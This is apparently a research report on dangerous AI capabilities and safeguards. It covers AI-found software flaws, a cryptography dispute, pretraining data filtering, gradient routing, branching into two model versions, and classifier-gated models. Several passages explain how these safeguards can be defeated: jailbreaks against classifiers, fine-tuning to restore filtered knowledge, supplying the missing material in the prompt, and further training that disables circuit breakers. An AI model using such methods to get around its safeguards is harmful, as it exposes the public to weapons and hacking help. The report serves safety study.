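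The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared the 97 patches with the 10,000 flaws and got a rate below 1%. That comparison is probably unfair, because the 10,000 include flaws that partners found and may have fixed themselves. In April, Mozilla alone shipped 271 fixes in Firefox 150 for flaws that Mythos found, according to the news site devtake. That is nearly three times the 97 patches on the dashboard a month later, so the dashboard evidently missed many repairs.

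Anthropic's dashboard later showed 421 patched flaws. The security company VulnCheck could find only 202 of them in the dashboard's underlying detailed list, and noted that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings to the software's maintainers.

OpenAI's main defensive product, Codex Security, scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. By April it had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. In June OpenAI reported that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had classified about 500,000 more as fixed. These larger totals aren't broken down by severity, so the 3,000 is more informative. OpenAI's work on Firefox is easier to judge because Mozilla assessed the results. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

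Both companies think the main difficulty is now the work people must do after a flaw is found, which is to check the report, write a patch and get users to install it. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A model that finds flaws faster gives these developers more reports to handle. OpenAI therefore pays security researchers to check reports and patches before they reach the maintainers. In its first five days, this effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

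### Did the fixes depend on exploits?

Most of this work required a model to find a flaw, show that it was real and suggest a repair. The largest share came from Mythos Preview, whose skill Anthropic attributes to general improvements. If Anthropic is right, Glasswing is evidence that defenders benefit from a model that can hack, but not that developers have to train models to hack.

OpenAI's guidance to customers suggests that most defenders don't need its most aggressive models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) recommends ordinary GPT‑5.5 with trusted access for the "vast majority" of defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and checking patches. It reserves GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems.

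But even the recommended version writes some exploits. In OpenAI's example, a defender wants to confirm that a patch works for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 builds a small vulnerable server and an attack on it. Without trusted access, it refuses and offers a harmless substitute, such as a program that checks which version of React is installed. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack against a live website.

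Anthropic has shown that defenders can benefit from a model without being able to ask it for exploits. Since August, large customers have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't give the model other instructions (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This restriction protects against misuse by customers, but the service doesn't show that a model without attack skills would find the same flaws, because Mythos 5 has those skills and may use them to check its findings.

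Writing exploits probably helps most in deciding which flaws to fix first, because an exploit shows how much control a flaw gives an attacker, which a crash alone wouldn't. GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known flaws in Firefox were more serious than people had thought. A maintainer with hundreds of reports and little time would want to know that.

By contrast, the 948 Linux exploits provide little evidence about defence. GPT-6 Cyber was reproducing vulnerabilities, apparently ones already on record, so the result measures its ability to attack and does not add to the number of vulnerabilities fixed.

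None of these totals separates fixes that needed an exploit from fixes that didn't. A useful trial would give some software projects a model that stops once it has triggered a flaw, give similar projects a model that goes on to write exploits, and count the serious flaws each group repairs. For now, the record is good evidence for giving defenders models that find and patch flaws, but much weaker evidence for training models to exploit them.

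### The dispute over AI and cryptography

In December 2026, a dispute over encryption raised the question of whether AI companies should look for some kinds of weakness at all. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported two advances made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a shortened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use.

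The companies kept later findings private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China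 might steal the work. On 8 December the agency pushed back on the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement doesn't mention a request to pause or announce a pause. The companies argue that testing their models on cryptography shows what a model can do before release and gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

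Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2012, had argued against slowing the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a dangerous discovery but should go on making discoveries. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years failing to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical result, so a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from finding it too. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

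Her argument is strong against a permanent halt but weaker against a short pause. Even if an adversary would eventually find the same weakness, it might take them another year, and that year is valuable while banks and governments are replacing their encryption. If discoveries are hard to contain, a laboratory that makes one early also gives spies something to steal. But the private findings prompted the NSA to urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and defenders might have started later without them.

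Leaving attack skills out of training would do little here, because finding a weakness in a cipher is mostly mathematics, and developers want their models to be good at mathematics. Companies were reportedly asked to stop using their models on a particular problem, which they can do without changing how they train them.

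## The case for training two versions of a model

Some people want developers to train two versions of a model, one without dangerous skills for the public and one with them for vetted users, such as security teams and virologists. This is a middle position between leaving the skills out of models and making them available to everyone.

A developer could train two models from scratch, one on all the data and one on filtered data, but that would nearly double the cost of pretraining. Three alternatives cost less. In branching, the developer pretrains a model on filtered data and then teaches a copy of it the removed material. The developer can also arrange training so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a marked set of parameters, and delete that set from the public version. Or it can keep a single model and put safety classifiers between the model and most users.

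### Teaching a copy what the original missed

Rathi and Radford suggest branching for companies that keep their models' weights private. They expect that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find doing so expensive.

Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when they began filtering out medical text. Starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. So a model evidently learns a lot of medicine from a limited amount of medical text, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to put the text back. But these models read that text at the start of training, and the experiment didn't measure how much more training it would take to teach medicine to a model that has finished training without it.

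*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much extra training the second version needs. The researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, then trained it further on an even mix of biology and other text. It needed about 85 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. Including the other text in the mix, the further training used roughly 5% as many tokens as the original training, which used 3.7 billion.

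They ran this test to see how hard an attacker would have to work, so a thief who steals the public version would also have to spend 5% of the training cost. For a frontier model, that would be a small expense for the developer but far too much for most criminals, though perhaps not for a government. The share for a frontier model may well be lower than 5%, since Rathi and Radford found that larger models need proportionally less training to recover what a filter removed.

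Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of branching in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and code. They then trained separate copies on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each copy did about as well in its field as a model trained from scratch on general text plus data from that field. The base model and all its branches together took no more computing power than one ordinary training run.

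They also tried a cheaper form of branching, in which each field gets a small set of add-on parameters, called an adapter, instead of a full copy of the model. Adapters worked well one at a time, but performance generally fell when they switched on several together. A user with clearance for both virology and cybersecurity would get a worse model than a user with clearance for one.

These experiments stop at pretraining. A commercial developer would also have to put each branch through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and would pay for those stages twice unless it could add the dangerous skill at the end. Adding it late is more plausible for hacking than for biology, because a developer can teach hacking with reinforcement learning tasks. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-5.5-Cyber, although there is no sign that it first filtered hacking out of the underlying general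 model.

### Anthropic's objection to filtering, and a reply

Researchers also discussed branching while debating whether filtering is worth doing at all. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, had explained on X why the company decided against filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared the explanation in a post, and other researchers replied.

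Wei wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had made little difference to what the models could do. Removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to protect less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a way past them.

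A co-author of an earlier filtering paper, apparently *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the harm to science depends on who uses which model. Perhaps only a few scientists need the dangerous knowledge, while most of the risk comes from the general public. A developer could then branch the model after pretraining. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might cover biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would further pretrain the other version on everything the filter had removed, and offer it only to people who registered in advance.

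The co-author also wanted to know how thorough Anthropic's filter had been, and whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones about biology. Doing so had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge in the co-author's own experiments. Others pointed out that Anthropic itself had published a more favourable result for filtering in 2025.

Another participant made a stronger version of Wei's point about tools. Even with a perfect filter, the developer would have to either train the model not to look up the missing material or monitor the model as it worked, and a developer that could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

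That argument holds for perfect safeguards, but real ones sometimes fail, and a filter limits the damage when they do. Filtering may also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length before it can help, which gives a classifier much more text to judge. Branching is therefore a reasonable answer to Wei's worry about science, but not to his worry about tools. It also depends on very few people needing the removed knowledge, which seems likely for the most dangerous virology but is much less likely for the broad range of chemistry and biology that Wei thought a useful filter would have to remove.

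### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Branching relies on a filter, and filters miss some of what they should catch. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a different approach called gradient routing. In ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and the training software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. These changes are called the gradient. Every example can change every parameter, so knowledge of any subject spreads through the whole model. Gradient routing limits which parameters a given example can change.

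Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. In their biology experiment, it worked like this:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer of the model for biology: 1 of its 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, which do much of the remaining processing.
2. They sorted the training text into articles labelled as biology, a sample of articles labelled as something else, and a large remainder that they treated as unlabelled.
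3. On biology articles, the whole model made the prediction, but the software then set the gradient to zero for every parameter outside the reserved part. Only the reserved parameters changed.
4. On the sample of other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
5. On the unlabelled remainder, they trained the model normally.
6. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted what those parameters had learned.

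The main attraction of this method is that it still works when many labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

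This happens because the reserved parameters soon become the part of the model that handles Spanish. The model already uses them to predict an unlabelled Spanish story, so training on that story mostly changes those parameters. Leakage into the rest of the model also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The Wikipedia experiment compared the method with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the loss in each area as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same performance with 38% less computing power.

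| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related fields | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology, but it lowered general knowledge by about 5% and did more damage to neighbouring fields than the narrow filter. The removal was also hard to reverse. Recovering the biology took about as much training as it did for the filtered models, and seven times as much as for a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

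For a developer who wants two versions, the model's quality before deletion matters just as much. In this experiment, the model had an 85% penalty in biology even with the reserved parameters still in place, so the vetted biologist would have got a bad biology model. The researchers then loosened the restrictions and reserved more parameters, which cut the penalty before deletion to 30%. Deletion still raised it to 88%. The expert version was now usable but clearly worse than an ordinary model, and the public version kept a little more biology than in the first attempt.

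Roland and colleagues' own method, GRAM, seems to avoid most of this loss. They add a separate module to each layer for each sensitive field. Training on virology always updates the virology module, but updates the shared part of the model only half the time. On general text, they occasionally switch on a module at random so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 combinations of access. Unlike adapters, the modules worked well together.

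When every document was correctly labeled, GRAM performed about as well as training a separate filtered model for each group of users, at a fifth of the training cost. When only half the data was labeled, it removed far more knowledge of the targeted fields than filtering or adapters did, but the removal was still far from complete. Without its modules, the model predicted text in those fields as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the other two methods. In tests with full labels on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more thorough as models grew, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

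Routing may also help developers who delete knowledge by other means. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reused Selective Gradient Masking and found that it makes a model's internal handling of biology more distinct from its handling of other subjects. The paper argues that unlearning does more damage to other knowledge when that knowledge overlaps with what is being removed.

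We can learn little about hacking from either routing experiment. Roland and colleagues used research papers as their cybersecurity data, so their module held knowledge about security rather than skill at breaking into systems. They also don't know whether the separation survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a model learns to attack software by getting better at programming, there is no separate set of documents to label, so the skill will develop in the shared part of the model and deleting a module won't remove it.

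### One model behind two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model without removing anything from either. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers those requests instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

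Mythos 5 has the cyber classifiers switched off. Anthropic also planned a programme to give biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on. Anthropic could therefore offer different access to different professions without training anything new. The current Fable and Mythos are again one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so the safeguards make little difference to an ordinary user doing that kind of work.

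Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is misleading, because Fable 5 has those capabilities. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes Fable 5's classifiers as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model is in use, separate from the weights. Anyone who copied the weights would have Mythos 5, and a user who could reliably get past the classifiers would have much the same thing until Anthropic noticed.

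Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, which some business customers will dislike.

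One clear advantage of classifiers over changing the training data is that they can cover skills nobody meant to teach. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. A developer can write a classifier for such a skill after discovering it, but would have to predict the skill in advance to filter the data or reserve parameters for it.

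Fable 5's safety also depends partly on leaving skills out of another model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can safely take over risky requests from Fable 5 because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that Anthropic deliberately didn't train on cyber tasks. The arrangement is safe only as long as Anthropic has a model with less hacking skill to fall back on.

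### Guarding the second version and choosing its users

Training two separate versions helps most if someone steals a model's weights. If the public version lacks the dangerous skills, the developer can run it on thousands of servers and keep the dangerous version on a few well-guarded ones. If both versions share weights, every server that runs the public model also holds the dangerous skills and becomes a target. GRAM has the same weakness if the developer serves everyone from one copy and switches modules on for some users, which is the setup that saves the most money. To avoid it, the developer would have to keep the modules off the public servers.

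The choice is simpler for open-weight models because users run them on their own machines and can remove any classifier. Only a version that really lacks the skill offers much protection. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before release.

When two versions share weights, the same interruption can also affect both. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and its notices indicate that US export controls applied to Mythos 5. A public model without the dangerous skills might have been more likely to stay available.

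However, a second set of weights costs money to train, test and run, and relatively few customers would use it. Each new general model would need a new specialist version, or vetted users would end up with a worse model than the public has for everything except hacking or virology. Classifiers avoid the need for a second model, which is probably why Anthropic chose them.

Every form of the proposal requires someone to decide who qualifies. Anthropic now offers its most capable models to vetted organisations through separate programmes for security and the life sciences. Organisations are easier to check than individuals, but the volunteers who maintain much important software may not belong to an organisation. Governments may also take part in the decision. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations only after the US government approved, which would have done little for organisations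 in other countries, such as a hospital in Portugal.

Vetting greatly reduces the number of people with access to the model, and the developer knows who they are. But a trusted employee could still misuse the model, or a criminal could steal that employee's login. This is a good tradeoff for knowledge that only a few specialists need, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. It is a worse one for finding software flaws, because millions of programmers have a legitimate reason to do that.

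### Five questions that divide the three positions

The choice between leaving dangerous skills out, teaching them openly and training two versions depends mainly on five questions:

1. **What does it cost to filter out weapons knowledge?** If a filter can remove dangerous biology and leave the rest intact, developers can omit it from every model. If much useful science goes with it, scientists will need a second version, or developers will have to leave the knowledge in and rely on classifiers.
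2. **How much hacking skill does a model gain without training aimed at it?** Supporters of omission need the answer to be "not too much". The more skill comes from ordinary programming, the less a developer can withhold from the public version by changing its training.
3. **Would AI development be slower?** Opponents of omission fear a loss of general ability, research speed or revenue. A second version could recover some of the revenue, but only by adding to the developer's costs.
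4. **Does training on attack make a model behave worse?** If it does, a specialist version could be dangerous even when all its users are trustworthy, and developers would have a reason not to build one.
5. **Does leaving a skill out help when others can put it back?** Omission and separate versions both lose much of their value if an attacker can cheaply retrain the public model, or download another one that already has the skill.

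## What filtering out weapons knowledge costs

Researchers can directly measure what a model loses from filtering by training one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two. Several teams have done this since 2025, nearly always with biology or medicine. Running the filter took little compute, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests. It is harder to tell how much of the dangerous knowledge filtering removed, and how much ordinary biology it removed as well.

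### Testing for dangerous knowledge with safe questions

Testers need to find out whether a model knows dangerous biology without publishing any in the test. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark* with multiple-choice questions about knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. A question might cover something a weapon-maker would have to learn first, or one component of the work. For example, a model that knows nothing about how scientists make existing viruses more transmissible probably can't help anyone design a new one. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material and anything under US export controls.

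WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The topics include the history of biological weapons, methods for rebuilding viruses from their genetic code, and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). One question asks which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus researchers often exploit to study herpesviruses.

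A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a series of working steps. TIME reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, although research at the time suggested it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

Another weakness of the test is that many of its questions can be answered without knowing the subject, which O'Brien and colleagues discovered when they used it to study filtering. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all got the same 405 questions right when they were shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together,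 so it is harder to work out the answer by comparing them. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice.

### Removing a twelfth of the web

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 research papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological weapons. A document passes if it contains fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of the web text passed this stage, and looking up words takes almost no computing power. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the relevant ones, but around half of everything it flagged was harmless. The second stage uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove.

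The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The final stage, the last 50 billion tokens, used higher-quality text, nearly a third of it academic. For one filtered model, they removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. For a second, they filtered the web text the same way but used the classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage, so they removed only 5% of that stage's documents. For a third, they used both the word list and the classifier in both stages. They topped up the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

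| Training data | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. The other general tests cover physical common sense, following a long passage, and choosing a sensible way to continue a description.

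The two versions of WMDP-Bio give different estimates of how much knowledge the filter removed. With the options shown, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the model in the third row scored 9 points above it, so half the measured knowledge remained. With the options hidden, filtering reduced the margin over guessing from 11.3 points to 1.8, and the model filtered with only the word list did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would make the hidden-option scores more accurate. But picking the right answer out of four may still reflect some useful knowledge.

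The losses elsewhere were small. Filtering with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Adding the classifier in the final stage removed nearly all of that loss. The two filtered models that used the classifier scored higher on average than the unfiltered one, but removing virology probably didn't make them more capable. Most of the gain came from the test of following a long passage, where the best filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 47%. That score also rose by eight to ten points when the researchers gave two of their models extra practice on exam questions. If scores can shift that far for reasons unrelated to biology, these tests could easily fail to detect a real loss of a point or two.

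The filter also removed a lot of text that has nothing to do with pathogens. Most of what it removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was harmless. One deleted page was a programmer's request for tools to stop people reverse-engineering his software. Another deleted text, from a set of translation exercises, mentioned drought monitoring in Africa. O'Brien and colleagues removed close to a tenth of the data, much of it benign, yet most scores hardly changed. They wrote in their summary of the work that this surprised them, and they came to think that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

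The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, and lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as reasons why filtering is difficult. The computing cost was negligible in this experiment, but filtering also required expert labour. O'Brien and colleagues could start from thousands of papers that Li and colleagues had already sorted, as part of a project that cost more than $200,000. For a subject with no such collection, a developer would have to pay experts to make one. That expense would still be very little for a company training a frontier model, though it might deter a university.

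### Where to draw the line

A classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold removes more dangerous material but also more chemistry and biology. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic measured this trade-off by training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

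At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, or a third of the knowledge the test could detect. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true share could be from about a quarter to two-fifths. The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, school and college science, prose, code or mathematics. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

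Two thirds of the measured knowledge therefore survived. A stricter threshold would have removed more, but the researchers found that filtering too aggressively mainly damages the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. This helps explain how Jerry Wei could say that Anthropic had decided against filtering even though its own researchers had published an encouraging result. A light filter does almost no harm but leaves most of the weapons knowledge in place. Wei objected to the heavier filter that a developer would need to make a real difference.

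The study also shows how hard it is to tell in advance whether a filter will work. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising dangerous documents. Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written rules did best in their initial test, but would have cost too much for the whole training set. They instead trained a much smaller model, which was nearly as accurate. They also tried a combined filter, in which the small model flagged documents and the large one checked them. A developer relying on the initial test would have chosen this combined filter, but a model trained on the data it produced had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the test was misleading because another model had written its documents, which differ from real web pages.

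The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on whole domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, which is another reason to expect that an effective filter will have to be broad. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't state a precise fact about a virus unless it has read it, and only a small share of documents contain it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so removing examples of it achieves much less.

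### Filtering words instead of documents

Most of the waste in these experiments comes from deleting whole documents. A long article on farming may be lost because of one paragraph about disease, or an economic report because it mentions a virus twice. Rathi and Radford tried removing only the tokens about the unwanted subject. Their models were too small to learn much about weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

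The main difficulty was labelling. People have sorted plenty of documents by subject, but nobody has sorted individual words, and the same word can belong to different subjects. "Virus" may refer to an infection or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford solved this in several steps:

1. They ran text through an existing language model from Google, along with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content.
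2. Another model wrote a description of each feature, and a third picked out the medical ones. About 600 remained after the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions.
3. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
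4. This process is far too slow for a full training set, so they used it on a sample and trained a small classifier to copy the results. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because the meaning of a word often depends on what follows it.

They then had two ways to use the labels. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but learns nothing from trying to predict them. In *removal*, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the token. Removal makes the surrounding text harder to follow, but it stops the model from learning medicine from context.

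To compare filtering tokens with filtering whole documents, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many thresholds, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, the models with token filtering kept more knowledge of biology than those with document filtering. As an older example of how much a model can learn from fragments, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from a training set of English pages because a few of those pages quoted French phrases. A document filter can only remove such a phrase by deleting the whole page.

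Token filtering was also far more thorough than document filtering, and the difference grew with model size. After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their answers to ordinary health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct, and some were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

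Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. This fits Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, where filtering also mostly harmed performance in the targeted subjects and closely related ones.

Rathi and Radford also found an unexpected drawback of document filtering when they trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, as a developer might with weapons. The model with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing more of the harmless ones. The researchers think this model had learned to detect words in a question that it had never been trained on.

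When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very strict threshold, since a large enough model will learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. But strict filters made Rathi and Radford's models worse at everything. Medicine is also easier to filter out than weapons knowledge, because it has a large and distinctive vocabulary.

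### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can try to restore filtered knowledge by further training the model on texts that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models further on 24,453 papers related to biological weapons (305 million tokens in total). After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. The best existing protections, which developers add after training, failed much sooner. Some failed even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles.

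In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues report that further training improved every model's score. Stephen Casper, one of the project's leaders, therefore goes too far when he says, in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. O'Brien and colleagues call their models resistant to tampering rather than "robust", because they expect that enough good data would undo the filter. They also admit that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run thousands. They have most faith in the difficulty of getting the data, since a criminal would have to find and sort thousands of relevant papers.

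Users can give a filtered model the missing information by pasting it into the prompt, without any training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. This stopped the filtered models from using the abstract, but further training disabled the safeguard.

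This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web, although the test made the task easy for the models because each abstract contained the answer to its question. A person trying to make a weapon would have to know what to look for, and would find it scattered across many papers, some of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool finds everything the model needs, a person could use the same tool without the model.

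The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with invented facts, then mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This didn't help, and in several tests the misinformed models did better on WMDP-Bio than models with the filter alone. The researchers suspect that even false papers gave the models enough general knowledge of the subject to guess well.

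### Models of genes and proteins

Some AI models work with biological sequences instead of language. A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of a protein, much as a chatbot learns to predict words, and researchers use it to predict what a mutation will do. These models could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers often release the weights, so they can't rely on safety classifiers and have relied on filtering the training data instead.

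The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left many viral sequences out of their training data. The filter made ESM3-open much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse at predicting those in other proteins. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of its dual-use abilities. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the loss the fine-tuning had reversed.

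*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, fills that gap for a different family of models, ESM-2. The researchers trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared several filters. These ranged from removing all viral proteins and anything closely related to them (4.8% of the data) to removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (about 0.1%).

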